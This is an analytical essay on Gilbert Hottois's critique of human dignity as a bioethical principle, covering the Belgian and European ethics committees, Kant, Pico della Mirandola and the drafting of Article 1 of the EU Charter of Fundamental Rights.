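# Gilbert Hottois's "Dignité et diversité des hommes" (2009) and the critique of human dignity

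## Hottois, his book and the many meanings of human dignity

*Dignité et diversité des hommes* ("Dignity and Diversity of Human Beings") is a book by the Belgian philosopher Gilbert Hottois (1946–2019), published in Paris by Vrin in 2009. Most of it deals with human dignity, the idea that human beings have a special worth that others must respect. The phrase appears in constitutions and treaties, and people appeal to it when they argue about euthanasia, cloning, embryo research or the sale of organs. Hottois held that people who make these appeals often bring in an undeclared doctrine of what human beings are and must remain, and that they use the word to close debates that should stay open. He objected to its use in bioethics, the field that deals with the moral questions of medicine and the life sciences, but not to everyday talk of dignity.

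### From technoscience to bioethics

Hottois was a professor at the Université libre de Bruxelles, where he had studied Romance philology and then philosophy. In *Gilbert Hottois y "Species Technica"*, his former student and later colleague Jean-Noël Missa (2021) quotes unpublished notes in which Hottois explains how he came to his subject. He had looked for truth and meaning in philosophers' books and been disappointed. He then asked why the philosophers of the 1960s and 1970s wrote so much about language, and concluded that they could not, or would not, think about a world that science and technique were remaking.

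He called what they avoided technoscience, meaning modern science as inseparable from technique and from acting on the world. In *Le signe et la technique* (1984), the book that made his name abroad, he contrasted language, which interprets human beings, with technique, which can alter them. Missa (2022) recounts in *Éloge de Gilbert Hottois* that Hottois inferred from this that humanity has no fixed essence and that nobody can foresee what techniques will make of it. He presented his later work on dignity as critical clarification, but he had given up on a stable human nature a quarter of a century before the 2009 book, so he already had a side in the debate.

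Hottois came to bioethics through politics. In the mid-1980s Wivina Demeester, the Belgian secretary of state for public health, was planning a national conference to bring together the country's religious and secular currents. Only the Catholic universities had worked seriously on bioethics by then, so she needed a secular figure and asked Hottois. In 1986 he founded a bioethics research centre in Brussels with Charles Susanne. From 1996 to 2010 he sat on the national advisory body, the Comité consultatif de Bioéthique de Belgique (the Belgian committee). He was also a member of the European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies (the European Group), which advises the European Commission. Late in life he turned to transhumanism, the view that humans may and should use technology to go beyond their present biological limits.

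Two more terms, autonomy and enhancement, recur in his writing on dignity. Autonomy is a person's capacity and right to decide about their own life and body. In *La dignité humaine*, the Cameroonian philosopher André Liboire Tsala Mbani (2007) explains that autonomy in medicine means that patients decide what is good for them and nobody imposes a good on them against their will, which is why doctors must obtain informed consent. Enhancement is the use of biomedical or other techniques to improve human capacities beyond treating disease. Hottois kept the English word when writing in French. In *Humanisme, transhumanisme, posthumanisme*, Hottois (2013) declined to revisit absolute objections to enhancement, which he attributed to theological, metaphysical, irrational or false reasons.

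### The book, the lecture and a failed search for a foundation

Hottois also gave a lecture on dignity in decision-making, translated into Spanish as *¿Qué papel tiene el principio de dignidad en la toma de decisiones?* ("What role does the principle of dignity play in decision-making?"). He says that the lecture draws widely on the book, but he does not mark which passages come from it, so a claim in the lecture may not appear in the book. Some of the material must be newer, because he cites a newsletter of July 2010 and counts the Belgian committee's opinions up to that year. He also says that he left the text as he delivered it, so he cannot have given the lecture before July 2010.

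Hottois's conference address very probably appeared in Boladeras i Cucurella's *Bioética* (2012), whose subtitle, "la toma de decisiones", was also the conference's theme. Boladeras had worked with Hottois in Brussels, according to a profile on bioeticanet.info (2023). He mentions her research group on dignity in a note.

Hottois (2009) also addressed diversity, the other half of the book's title, in a journal article. He defended technoscience as a means of preserving and promoting cultural, technological and natural diversity, and warned against letting diversity serve inequality and discrimination.

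Hottois says in the lecture that he took up dignity because of a large research project involving the international union of academies, the European Science Foundation and UNESCO. Its organisers were concerned that critics in various parts of the world dismissed human rights as too modern and too Western. Dignity seemed older, and the organisers supposed it was truly universal, so it might supply the single unquestionable principle on which all human rights could rest. Between 2005 and the end of 2007, the project held conferences in Jerusalem, Rabat, Barcelona and Vadstena, Sweden, to study the notion in every period, country and discipline.

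The first conference disappointed this hope, because participants repeatedly found that the historical evidence did not support a concept of dignity common to the great religious traditions. At the second, some held that dignity is an intrinsic human worth that comes from God or nature and does not depend on anyone's will. Others called this metaphysical or theological fundamentalism and feared its dogmatic consequences. Participants at the third concluded that the debate was not over and should never be entirely over. At the last, they asked what dignity amounts to for someone who is not a citizen of a democratic state under the rule of law. Dignity was supposed to be the foundation of human rights, but by then the participants were asking which rights could protect dignity.

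Tsala Mbani, who defends dignity, would not accept that this failure shows a lack of common ground. He finds in many cultures the same demand, older than any philosophical formulation, that something is due to human beings simply because they are human. His examples include the laws of Manu in India, the duties to orphans and the poor in the Koran, and Antigone's insistence on burying her brother. These are real similarities in how people treat the weak and the dead, but people can agree on burying a brother without agreeing on whether an embryo has dignity, or on what gives it any. The project broke down over questions like those about the embryo.

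### What the word applies to, and what it means

In the lecture, Hottois sorts the confusion using two terms from traditional logic, extension (the range of things a concept applies to) and comprehension (its content or meaning).

People ascribe dignity to many different things. They ascribe it to humans in every state, from the embryo to the brain-dead patient and the corpse, and to organs, cells, gametes and genes as well as the whole body. They also ascribe it to communities as well as individuals, to activities such as sport, and to ways of being born and dying. Some want to include animals, or everything alive. Extending dignity this far can affect which practices people condemn. The Swiss constitution, for example, contains the phrase "dignity of the creature", and Hottois reports that many people would stretch it to the dignity of Creation. On that basis they can condemn any transfer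 of genes into another organism without considering individual applications.

He lists three oppositions in the meaning of dignity. First, dignity may be intrinsic, a worth said to belong to every human being by nature, whether or not anyone recognises it. Or it may depend on recognition in a given context, and can therefore vary, come in degrees and even disappear. Second, it may consist in an essence that all humans share or in what makes each individual unique and irreplaceable. Third, it may agree with autonomy, stand in permanent tension with it, or flatly oppose it.

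Cloning illustrates the opposition between essence and uniqueness. In *La bioética un desafío para la política, la ontología y la ética*, Velásquez Fandiño (2013) reports that one argument against cloning in the debates of Hottois's two committees was the threat to individual uniqueness. This argument has force if dignity lies in being unlike anyone else, but if dignity lies in a shared humanity, a clone has as much of it as everyone else, and the objection to cloning needs another basis.

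The phrase "dying with dignity" brings most of these ambiguities together. Hottois cites the philosopher Max Charlesworth, who would rather say "dying with autonomy", and others who think that campaigners for euthanasia confuse dignity with quality of life. Hottois thinks the phrase can properly refer to autonomy, quality of life and dignity. In his view, a person is free to judge (autonomy) that in certain circumstances (quality of life) they can no longer live with enough dignity, both in their own eyes and, as they perceive it, in the eyes of others. Their last dignity then consists in choosing to end a life they find unbearable.

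This use of the word assumes that a person can have too little dignity, which is impossible if dignity is intrinsic. An opponent of euthanasia who believes dignity is intrinsic will answer that the patient never lost any, however the illness feels or looks, and that killing the patient fails to respect it. Hottois says that those who refuse this freedom confuse dignity with the sanctity of life. That seems too quick, because he has just listed intrinsic worth among the established meanings of the word, and his opponents may be using that meaning instead of his. If the word is as ambiguous as he claims, neither side can win by accusing the other of misusing it.

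### A European word

Dignity is also much less common in bioethics than many people believe. In the lecture, Hottois reports that the first edition of the American *Encyclopedia of Bioethics* (1978) has no entry on it and only about ten references in the index, and that the index of the five-volume 1995 edition does not list the word. He finds it twice in *Principles of Biomedical Ethics*, the standard American textbook by Tom Beauchamp and James Childress, once in a quotation and once in a remark on its vagueness.

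Index counts are weak evidence, since an editor can list the same concern under "respect for persons", a heading that does appear in the textbook's index. But the broad picture does not depend on them, because Tsala Mbani, who argues from the opposite side, also observes that the four principles of the American approach (autonomy, beneficence, non-maleficence and justice) leave out dignity. He blames ideology for the omission and wants dignity added.

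For Europe, Hottois relies on a survey published in 2000, which Peter Kemp and Jacob Rendtorff coordinated as an answer to the American approach. Its four principles are autonomy, dignity, integrity and vulnerability, of which only autonomy is also explicitly on the American list. In his summary of the findings, Germany and Austria treat dignity as an intrinsic worth that covers embryos and foetuses, and France places it at the centre of bioethics and bioethics law. Ireland also gives it a central role, while British legal thinking uses autonomy instead and does not mention dignity directly. Spain is divided between a Catholic tradition of intrinsic dignity and a strong Anglo-American influence. Belgium's plural society gives dignity limited recognition, especially where it would entail legal prohibitions.

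Kemp and Rendtorff conclude that consensus is very hard to reach, with the greatest disagreement over embryos and euthanasia. But they also found that most countries interpret dignity as intrinsic worth, while a minority interpret it in terms of autonomy. This refutes the idea of a single European meaning, but the disagreement is fairly orderly, so it gives less support to Hottois's stronger claim that the uses of the word are irreducibly diverse.

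### Two committees

His most detailed evidence comes from the two committees he sat on. He selected the passages himself, as a member with firm views, and he does not always say how many colleagues supported them.

The Belgian committee issued some 50 opinions between 1996 and 2010 and, according to Hottois, seldom appealed to dignity. Its first opinion, on euthanasia, sets out four positions, including one opposed to euthanasia in every form, and does not mention the principle of dignity.

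Opinion 2 (1997) explains part of the distrust. It concerns the Oviedo Convention, the Council of Europe's treaty on human rights and biomedicine, which Belgium had neither signed nor ratified at the time. A large part of the committee was wary of the role the treaty gives to dignity. The passage Hottois quotes contrasts the classic human rights texts, founded on the freedom of individuals already born, with a convention founded on the dignity of the human being. If each person decides what their own dignity requires, the two foundations are compatible. But if the state may protect people's dignity against their will, any restriction becomes possible, and one religious or ideological group could impose its conception on everyone else. The worry is serious, but the passage uses history selectively, since the 1948 Universal Declaration, which it cites for freedom, declares in its first article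 that all human beings are born free and equal in dignity and rights.

Later opinions are more mixed than Hottois's overall verdict suggests:

- Opinion 10 (1999), on reproductive cloning, records deep divisions, and dignity seemed to favour those who wanted a complete ban. Yet all members agreed that if a clone were born despite a ban, none of the arguments could count against its dignity as a human being.
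- Opinion 33 (2005), on genetic modification for therapy or enhancement, contains the argument that dignity requires respect for what nature has given. It also contains a reply that calls this argument emotional and describes the undefined notion of dignity as an ideal mask for "bioconservative" positions, meaning those that would ban or strictly limit technical change to human nature.
- Opinion 43 (2007), on trade in parts of the human body, has a section that turns dignity round. It rejects a total ban on selling organs as moral paternalism, then cites Adam Smith for the idea that exchange and commerce give humans their specific dignity. A rival section derives from dignity an unconditional respect for the body.
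- Opinion 44 (2008), on halting the growth of children with severe mental disabilities, includes the claim that the treatment deprives them of dignity. It also concedes that defenders and opponents of the practice can both invoke the notion.

Hottois concludes that dignity is rare in the committee's work and is explicitly criticised where it appears. This is true of the early years, but by 2007 and 2008 some members were basing arguments on it. He half admits this when he notes a revival and adds that "we" must stay alert. The unanimous sentence on clones is also more awkward for him than he allows. In it, a pluralist committee affirmed that a person has a worth that no argument can remove, however they came into the world. This looks very much like intrinsic dignity, and the committee agreed on it without first settling where it comes from.

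Dignity was prominent in the European Group, whereas it had been marginal in Brussels. Hottois lists nine opinions that treat it as a fundamental principle, in particular against commerce in the human body. After 2000 the Group regularly cited the Charter of Fundamental Rights of the European Union, whose first article declares human dignity inviolable. Hottois singles out Opinion 20 (2005), on electronic implants in the body, which describes dignity as the very basis of fundamental rights and a given reality inherent in the human essence. He finds this wording saturated with philosophical assumptions, and it is hard to disagree, because a reader who doubts that there is a human essence cannot accept it. Francesco Busnelli went further in the July 2010 newsletter, calling dignity a European "superprinciple", opposed to American autonomy and meant to limit what individuals may choose, though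 this was a signed article and not an opinion of the Group.

To explain why two advisory bodies with a member in common differed so much, Hottois points to the wish for a European moral identity distinct from the American one, the weight of Christianity and especially the Catholic Church, and the influence of France and Germany. He also notes that every opinion of the Group has to refer to international texts that already put dignity first, so some of the mentions of dignity he counts were obligatory, whatever the members thought.

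Procedure probably mattered as well. Hottois wrote in an earlier essay, which Velásquez Fandiño discusses, that the Belgian committee tends to spell out dissent while the European Group looks for consensus. A committee that publishes its disagreements will include any objections its members raise to dignity, whereas one that wants a common text has good reason to choose a word with several meanings, which everyone can more easily accept. The contrast between the two bodies may therefore owe as much to how they wrote their opinions as to what their members believed about human beings.

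## The case against dignity as intrinsic worth

In 2003 the American bioethicist Ruth Macklin published a short editorial in the *British Medical Journal* titled "Dignity is a useless concept". She argued that appeals to dignity either restate a more precise idea, such as respect for persons, confidentiality or the ban on discrimination, or serve as slogans in place of an argument. She took the "right to die with dignity", for example, to mean only respect for a patient's autonomy. *Human Dignity and Bioethics*, from the President's Council on Bioethics, quotes her conclusion that medical ethics could drop the concept "without any loss of content". Hottois reports in the lecture that she also suspected the Roman Catholic Church of helping to spread the use of the term.

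The editorial drew many replies. *The death of dignity is greatly exaggerated* (2020) reviews them and finds that some critics attacked a claim Macklin had not made. Roberto Andorno, a legal scholar who served on UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee, did engage with her argument. In a 2005 article that Hottois quotes in the lecture, he grants that people use "dignity" loosely, too often and sometimes as a knock-out argument that spares them any explanation. But he insists that respect for persons is only the consequence of their dignity and so cannot replace it. In *Human Dignity and Human Rights as a Common Ground*, Andorno (2009) compares dignity to a bell and respect to its sound. Without dignity, he says, we are left with the circular claim that we must respect persons because they deserve respect.

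The comparison is weaker than it looks, because if dignity just means the worth that makes people deserve respect, then saying they deserve it "because they have dignity" is still circular. To avoid this, Andorno would have to say what this worth consists in. In the 2005 article he places its ultimate foundation in metaphysics or theology, and adds that the most common argument appeals to the spiritual nature of the soul. He then sets the matter aside, because he thinks people can recognise dignity in social life without agreeing on the theory behind it.

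Andorno's better reply is that newborns and comatose patients make no autonomous choices, yet doctors may not do as they like with them. *Human Dignity as a Component of a Long-Lasting and Widespread Conceptual Construct* adds cases involving competent adults. If respecting people's worth were the same as respecting their autonomy, voluntary slavery and dire poverty would not in themselves violate dignity, which only some libertarians would accept. Macklin could fall back on "respect for persons", which is broader than autonomy, but that phrase is hardly more precise than the one she wants to remove. She therefore goes too far in calling dignity useless.

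Hottois thinks the concept of human dignity has a partisan use. It serves the interests of one current of philosophy and draws everyone else, without their realising it, towards essentialist, spiritualist and sometimes even creationist positions that are not their own. He compares this to a sale in which the buyer of "human dignity" also gets a theory of human nature, a doctrine of natural law and perhaps a religion.

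On practical matters Hottois is closer to Andorno than his tone suggests. He too believes that people can often agree on rules while disagreeing about foundations, and he does not regret the disagreement, since he thinks freedom of thought depends on it. The two differ when people disagree about the practice as well. In his own article, for example, Andorno starts from the worth of each individual, which few would dispute, and later adds a "collective" dignity that belongs to humanity as such and sets limits to reproductive cloning and to genetic changes that descendants would inherit. He calls this second dignity derivative, but deriving it requires the further premise that the integrity of the species has a worth of its own. Someone who accepted dignity in order to protect prisoners and patients never agreed to that premise. Hottois seems right to worry about this kind of extension.

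### An argument in four steps

Hottois does not number his premises, but the argument in the lecture runs roughly as follows:

1. Some people assert absolute values, and never all people.
2. The belief in dignity as an intrinsic, absolute worth belongs to one family of philosophers, the idealist metaphysicians, who are often religious.
3. People who cite intrinsic dignity as neutral common ground hide this allegiance.
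4. So an appeal to intrinsic dignity cannot settle disputes in a plural society.

The observation that absolute values never have everyone's assent is hard to deny. It lets Hottois move from asking what human dignity is to asking who decides, and who has the power to define it for everyone.

By itself, though, the lack of universal assent to intrinsic dignity proves little, since a value can be sound even if some people reject it. Many people reject freedom of thought, and Hottois would not give it up on their account. He says that his criticism applies to every form of foundationalism, the attempt to rest norms on an ultimate truth that is not itself open to debate. Presumably he would add that he holds his own values differently, since he describes principles as human and historical creations. That makes his position consistent, but it means that his objection applies only to people who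 place their values beyond discussion, and not to a defender of intrinsic dignity who is willing to argue for it.

### What comes with Kant

The argument therefore depends mostly on the claim that intrinsic dignity belongs to one philosophical tradition. Hottois's main evidence is how bioethicists use Immanuel Kant, whom they cite in text after text.

Kant held that things have a price, so something of equal value can replace them, but that a person has no equivalent. He called this kind of worth dignity. He tied it to autonomy, by which he meant that a rational being gives itself the moral law. Dignity requires us to treat people as ends, never merely as means. Andorno concludes that researchers may not experiment on anyone without informed consent, however valuable the knowledge, and that the law must prevent anyone from inducing poor people to sell their organs.

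Bioethicists who quote this much believe that they have explained everything, Hottois complains: dignity, its universality and its tie to freedom. He lists what they pass over:

- **Free will joined to reason.** Kant assumes that a will is free when it follows the law of reason, so that real freedom and morality cannot pull apart.
- **Dualism.** The person is more than a physical being and belongs partly to an order that the senses cannot reach.
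- **Christian faith.** Kant came from Pietism, a devout form of Protestantism, and held on to the immortality of the soul.
- **Purpose in nature.** Kant thinks of nature as directed towards ends. He wrote before Darwin, and Hottois finds his imagination closer to creationism than to evolution.

Hottois doubts that everyone who cites Kant would accept all this, even as a plausible hypothesis.

The French Marxist philosopher Lucien Sève held that Kant's ethics stands without these presuppositions. Hottois disagrees, above all about intrinsic values, but he gives almost no argument, and Sève seems to be right about most of the list. In the *Critique of Practical Reason* (1788), Kant brings in God and immortality only after he has set out the moral law, to explain how virtue and happiness could finally coincide. The duty to treat people as ends does not depend on them. Purpose in nature does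 appear in some of his arguments, including one against suicide, but a modern Kantian can drop those and keep the distinction between price and dignity. Kant's idea of dignity does, however, depend on the link between free will and reason. *The Concept of Dignity and Its Use in End-of-Life Debates* sums up his view without mentioning a soul, saying that humans have dignity because their nature makes them capable of rational thought, autonomous choice and moral action. An empiricist may still doubt that reason and freedom are so closely linked, but this is an ordinary philosophical dispute that involves no hidden religious assumptions.

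### Embryos, comatose patients and the human essence

Hottois's case is stronger against the secular reading of Kant. If dignity comes from the capacity for reason, it is unclear why an embryo or a permanently comatose patient should have any. The usual answer is that they share in human nature, to which reason belongs. Tsala Mbani draws on the French geneticist Axel Kahn to argue that anyone who ties personhood to mental capacities risks denying dignity to people whose capacities fall short.

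Hottois explains that this answer requires idealism, the view that universals exist, including a human essence that all individual humans share. If that essence is immaterial, and especially if it is a soul, no examination of a body can show that it is missing. It can be fully present in an embryo or a patient with advanced dementia without any sign of consciousness, language or choice. A nominalist holds that only individuals exist and that "human" is a word for those who resemble one another, so there is no essence to ascribe to the embryo. An empiricist relies on experience, which shows only the capacities that a particular being has or lacks.

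Basing dignity on a human essence also excludes other animals from it. Hottois refers to Peter Singer's essay "All Animals Are Equal", in which Singer criticises human dignity for raising one species above the rest by claiming that it has a superior intrinsic worth. A comatose human shows fewer mental capacities than a healthy dog. Anyone who grants dignity to the patient but not to the dog must therefore base the distinction on something other than capacities, which Hottois thinks is usually a spiritual substance that sets humans apart from nature.

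He says that extending dignity in this way is harder, or even impossible, for nominalists, empiricists, utilitarians and materialists. It is harder, but not impossible. *Dignity as recognition respect*, which discusses three infants at the centre of British court cases about life support, defends a use of the word that covers beings who are not agents. The same article describes the philosopher Suzy Killmister's narrower view that dignity is the capacity to uphold one's principles. On her view, infants do not have dignity but still count morally. A nominalist can therefore protect comatose patients by drawing the boundary of dignity more widely or by using another concept, but cannot claim to have found that boundary in the nature of things.

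### Secular rank and natural law

Another secular defence leaves human nature aside. The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron treats dignity as a rank, which a person can hold without having a soul or an essence. Societies once reserved high rank for nobles, and Waldron argues that modern law has raised everyone to it. Dijon (2021), in *La dignité de la condition humaine*, reports that the jurist Marc Cottereau applies this idea by treating dignity as an equal status for holding and enjoying rights. Cottereau reads the US Supreme Court's 1954 ruling against segregated schools as a first step in raising racial minorities to equal rank.

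Waldron's account shows that dignity as such does not belong to a single philosophical tradition. Hottois could reply that he is attacking only intrinsic dignity, whereas a legal rank exists because people recognise it. This reply works, but it means he can no longer assume that every legal text that puts dignity first presupposes an idealist metaphysics, since some of the drafters may have had rank in mind. The idea of rank does not settle the hard cases either. Cottereau uses it to defend a right to abortion, while granting for the sake of argument that the foetus is a person.

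Xavier Dijon, an emeritus professor of law at Namur, wrote his article to refute Cottereau, arguing from natural law, the tradition that looks for the source of law in human nature. He says liberal theories begin with free adults who make a contract, and leave out the fact that somebody had to give birth to them. In his view, human beings are tied to others before they choose anything. People therefore recognise dignity through the intellect and cannot decide it by an act of will. Dignity includes a person's body, history and ties as well as their freedom. Dijon points out that the Universal Declaration of 1948 declares rights rather than granting them.

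Dijon is a more interesting opponent than the one Hottois describes. He builds on flesh, birth and family, which is nearly the reverse of Kant's dualism, so the label "idealist" does not suit him. He is right that nobody enters the world by contract, but our dependence on others does not imply that we have intrinsic worth, or that an embryo has it. Dijon seems to recognize this gap, because he asks whether his case can convince anyone who does not relate the human condition to a spiritual transcendence. *Reclaiming human dignity*, which bases dignity on being instead of doing, likewise ends up affirming the "sacredness of life". Both works support a narrower claim than the one Hottois makes. Those who ascribe full dignity to every human being, at every stage and by nature, tend to rely on an essence, and often on a religion, though they are not always idealists.

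A religious origin would not make the claim that humans have dignity false. Andorno notes that human rights come from the European Enlightenment and that this history does not invalidate the claim that everyone has them. Likewise, Macklin's suspicion about the Catholic Church, even if correct, is no objection to the concept of dignity, and neither is Kant's Pietism. The relevant question is whether the claim still needs the religious premise today. Hottois sometimes asks this, but at other times he seems to treat the religious origin as a sufficient objection.

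### Pico's chameleon

Hottois also argues that the tradition contains a different idea of dignity, which bioethicists hardly ever cite. He finds it in the *Oration on the Dignity of Man* by the Italian nobleman and philosopher Giovanni Pico della Mirandola (1463–1494), who calls the human being a chameleon. In Pico's retelling of the creation, God gives every other creature a fixed nature and leaves Adam without one. God tells him, "We have made you neither celestial nor terrestrial, neither mortal nor immortal", so that he may shape himself as he prefers (translation from Source Library's *man his own maker*).

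Hottois concludes that human dignity is a "free ontological plasticity", the ability to become something else. If he is right, changing human nature by technical means need not offend dignity and may even express it. The transhumanist Nick Bostrom shares this view. Hottois also likes the independence of Pico, who claimed to have studied all the schools and to belong to none.

Pico is a strange alternative to Kant, because in his account Adam's freedom is a gift from God. Hottois admits that the idea belongs to the framework of its time, but says that it tends to exceed that framework. He may well be right. But if he can keep Pico's freedom without the God who grants it, Sève can keep Kant's dignity without the immortal soul. Hottois needs to explain why he accepts the first move and refuses the second, but he doesn't do so in the lecture.

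The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Giovanni Pico della Mirandola* (2008, revised 2024), by the historian of philosophy Brian Copenhaver, denies that Pico's speech is about human dignity. Pico wrote it to introduce 900 theses for a public debate in Rome, which the pope stopped, and he never delivered it, published it or gave it a title. An edition of 1504, ten years after his death, was the first to describe it with the words "on the dignity of man". According to The New York Review of Books, "dignity" occurs only twice in the text, neither time in connection with man. Copenhaver thinks Pico wanted to persuade people that they could save their souls by turning themselves into angels, with the help of magic and Kabbalah, the Jewish mystical tradition. If so, Pico was looking for a way out of the human condition rather than celebrating it.

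Copenhaver told The Thinker's Garden that the familiar reading arose when followers of Kant saw *dignitas* in the title, did not notice that an editor had put it there, and read Kant's idea of dignity back into the speech. The historian Jacob Burckhardt then spread the mistake to a very large audience after 1860. If this is right, the text Hottois uses against Kant owes its fame as a work on dignity to Kantians. Hottois was following what historians commonly said, and he could not have known Copenhaver's 2019 book. He can also answer that dignity as self-making now has its own defenders, whatever Pico meant, just as rejecting the religious origins of intrinsic dignity does not refute it. But he would then have to defend the idea without the authority of a Renaissance classic.

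It also has a weakness that intrinsic dignity avoids. Jean-Paul Sartre located human dignity in the freedom to make oneself. Tsala Mbani calls this view elitist because it grants dignity only to those who manage to express their freedom in their acts. The objection applies equally to Hottois's Pico. One can soften it by saying that the ability to shape oneself is enough, whether or not a person uses it, but a comatose patient lacks that ability too. Hottois would have to protect such patients on other grounds, and the passage on Pico does not provide any.

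### Concealment and disagreement

The charge of concealment is the weakest part of the argument. Hottois rightly observes that an implicit presupposition can pass as accepted and so escape debate. He adds that many bioethicists who cite Kant would be glad for the spiritualist side of Kant's ethics to remain implicit, but this is a claim about motives, and he names nobody. The defenders of dignity discussed here are fairly open about their presuppositions. Andorno says that the foundation is metaphysical or theological, and Dijon ends his article with spiritual transcendence. The European Group's opinion on implants, to which Hottois strongly objects, refers explicitly to the human essence.

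Legal texts more often leave dignity undefined. Andorno gives two reasons: no definition of so basic a concept would satisfy everyone, and a rigid one can cause trouble when courts apply it. In another article, *A noção paradoxal de dignidade humana*, he remarks that the law treats dignity as self-evident and affirms it without proof, and he sees in this both its strength and its weakness. Drafters who leave a word open so that people of different convictions can sign are not hiding a doctrine. But a later reader can still read a doctrine into the word and present it as what everyone signed, and Hottois's charge is right to that extent.

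Hottois's conclusion does not depend on anyone concealing their metaphysics. Suppose two people disagree about whether an embryo has intrinsic dignity. If one of them says that embryo research violates human dignity, they are only restating their side of the disagreement, even if they are open about their metaphysics. This would be so even if embryos did have dignity, because the speaker has not yet given the other person a reason to believe it. The argument requires only that people disagree about absolute values, and that they disagree about intrinsic dignity in exactly the cases that committees have to discuss.

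But the same reasoning applies to autonomy. Someone who thinks that nobody should sell a kidney will not change their mind on hearing that the seller chose freely, because they dispute that free choice is enough. Hottois barely examines this. In a note to the lecture, he says that people must exercise their autonomy with respect for the autonomy of others, and then that autonomy is not the subject of his study. His case against intrinsic dignity gives no reason to replace it with autonomy as the value that ends discussion. He does not propose to do so, since he wants several principles with no rigid ranking.

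## Dignity as a ground for legal bans

Ten years before the lecture, Hottois had a chance to get this preference into a European legal text. In 1999 and 2000, a body called the Convention, made up mostly of parliamentarians and government representatives, was drafting the Charter of Fundamental Rights of the European Union. Romano Prodi, the president of the European Commission, asked the European Group for a report on the Charter and new technologies. Capurro (2002), in *The European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies*, dates the report to 23 May 2000.

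### Two versions of Article 1

Hottois kept his notes from the Group's debate on the first article and draws on them in the lecture. The members compared two wordings:

- Under the heading "Dignity and freedom of the human person", everyone has the right to respect for their dignity and their freedom, and for their rights.
- Under the heading "Dignity of the human person", everyone has the right to respect for their dignity, their freedoms and their rights.

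The sentences are nearly the same, but the first puts freedom on the same level as dignity, and the second treats freedom as following from dignity. After a long debate most members chose the first. They argued that affirming the inalienable worth of the person does not explain what a person is or which acts offend that worth. One group could then impose its conception of dignity on everyone else, the danger the Belgian committee had seen in the Oviedo Convention. If the article named both values, anyone who saw an abuse of one could appeal to the other. The minority believed that dignity, rightly understood, has a single universal meaning and cannot conflict with freedom. The majority replied that the minority's text did not explain what dignity "rightly understood" was.

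Hottois reports that the drafters "unfortunately (and symptomatically)" kept the minority's version, which isn't quite accurate. The Praesidium of the Convention (2000), its steering committee, published Article 1 as: "Human dignity is inviolable. It must be respected and protected." The minority's wording at least mentioned freedoms, which the drafters left out. They had probably not chosen between the Group's two options. Their draft of 5 May, more than two weeks older than the Group's report, already had a paragraph on dignity alone, followed by one on equality before the law.

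The idea behind the majority's version did reach the Convention. The Italian jurist Stefano Rodotà was a member of the Convention and, according to CORDIS's *Commission creates new group for ethics science and new technologies*, of the Group, alongside Hottois. He and two colleagues proposed that "the dignity and the freedom of a human being are inviolable". Their amendment is one of many in the Convention Praesidium's *Draft Charter of Fundamental Rights of the European Union* (2000). Sylvia-Yvonne Kaufmann wanted to add a right to develop one's personality freely, arguing that freedom stems from dignity. Lord Goldsmith, for Britain, wanted to replace the article with a statement of purpose because he feared that courts would have to enforce a right of uncertain scope. Others wanted to move dignity to the preamble, some because they did not consider it a right and one because he thought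 it too fundamental for an ordinary article.

The final wording closely follows the first article of Germany's 1949 constitution, the Basic Law. *European Charter of Fundamental Rights Is Approved for Presentation* (2000) notes that the Convention's chairman, Roman Herzog, had been president of the German constitutional court. Hottois's remark about German influence therefore looks sound, but Europe also had other models. *Article 1*, a page from the EU's fundamental rights agency (FRA), collects national constitutions, and those of Sweden, Finland, Ireland and the Czech Republic all mention dignity and freedom together. Poland's calls dignity the source of freedoms and rights, which is close to what the Group's minority believed.

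Freedom is more present in the rest of the Charter than Hottois suggests. The preamble lists dignity, freedom, equality and solidarity as "indivisible" values. He is right that the word "freedom" does not occur in the first chapter, titled "Dignity", but Article 3, in that chapter, requires free and informed consent in medicine, and Article 5 forbids slavery. The drafters also explain that nobody may use a right in the Charter to harm the dignity of "another person", which does not directly support a law that protects people's dignity against their own will. In their note on Article 13, however, they ask researchers to exercise their freedom "having regard to Article 1". Nothing asks those who appeal to dignity to have regard to the freedom of research, although the Group's majority had wanted a check in both directions.

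Religious conservatives did not get what they wanted either. Three members of the Convention proposed that the right to life in Article 2 should run from conception or from life's "beginning", but the Convention adopted none of these amendments. In October 2000 COMECE (2000), the secretariat of the Catholic bishops' conferences in the EU, complained of the Charter's "individualist approach" and regretted that it had no general clause guaranteeing absolute respect for human life and dignity. The drafters placed dignity first in the Charter without deciding whether an embryo has it. The text therefore leaves room for the doctrine Hottois feared but does not state it.

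### From banning an act to banning an opinion

Hottois objects to a ban that is final, applies to everyone and rests on a dogmatic conception of dignity, because he thinks such a ban leads to a ban on discussing it. His objection is only partly to what is forbidden, and he says he is not necessarily in favour of euthanasia, eugenics, cloning or the free use of one's own body.

Hottois illustrates this with reproductive cloning. If a parliament forbids it after a public debate and a vote, the law's authority comes only from that procedure, and the same procedure can repeal it. The state can consistently punish someone who clones a human being, but not someone who says that the law is mistaken. If the ban instead expresses a truth about human nature that does not depend on any vote, a critic of the ban is denying that truth. Hottois considers it a logical consequence that the state could then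 treat even the expression of reservations as a crime.

This conclusion follows only with a further premise, that a state may punish people for denying fundamental truths, and a believer in natural law can reject that premise. Someone may hold that murder is wrong by nature and still let philosophers defend murder in print. A majority that makes no metaphysical claims can also vote to silence its critics. Hottois cites no case in which a state prosecuted anyone for criticising a cloning ban.

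The Charter does little to support his inference. Article 11 protects the freedom to hold and express opinions, though the drafters allow the restrictions found in the European Convention on Human Rights, including some for the protection of morals. Nothing in Article 1 or Article 3 makes dissent an offence. The Charter also does not address private individuals, so a scientist who cloned a human being would break a national law rather than the Charter. *Exploring the limits of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights* quotes Article 51, under which the Charter applies to EU institutions, and to member states "only when they are implementing Union law".

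Germany is a better test because it has had the relevant laws for decades. Its Basic Law puts dignity first and forbids parliament to amend that principle, and its Embryo Protection Act of 1990 makes cloning a crime. Germans have openly and lawfully criticised the Act ever since. Debate has sometimes been blocked there without any law requiring it. In 1989 organisers withdrew invitations to Peter Singer after protests against his views on ending the lives of severely disabled newborns. Hottois complains in the lecture of a tendency to demonise free critical thought, and the Singer affair supports that complaint much better than his claim about criminal law.

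A weaker version of his argument survives, because critics of an entrenched ban can speak freely and still be unable to change it. If a German court decided that the Basic Law's guarantee of dignity itself forbids cloning, no parliamentary majority could lift the ban. In the EU, the Charter became legally binding in 2009, the year of Hottois's book, according to *Charte des droits fondamentaux de l'Union européenne*, a page from the EU's data protection supervisor (EDPS). Removing the cloning ban from Article 3 would now require the agreement of every member state. But democracies also entrench free elections and the ban on torture, and few people object, so Hottois needs to show why a ban on cloning should not be entrenched too.

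### Principle and rule

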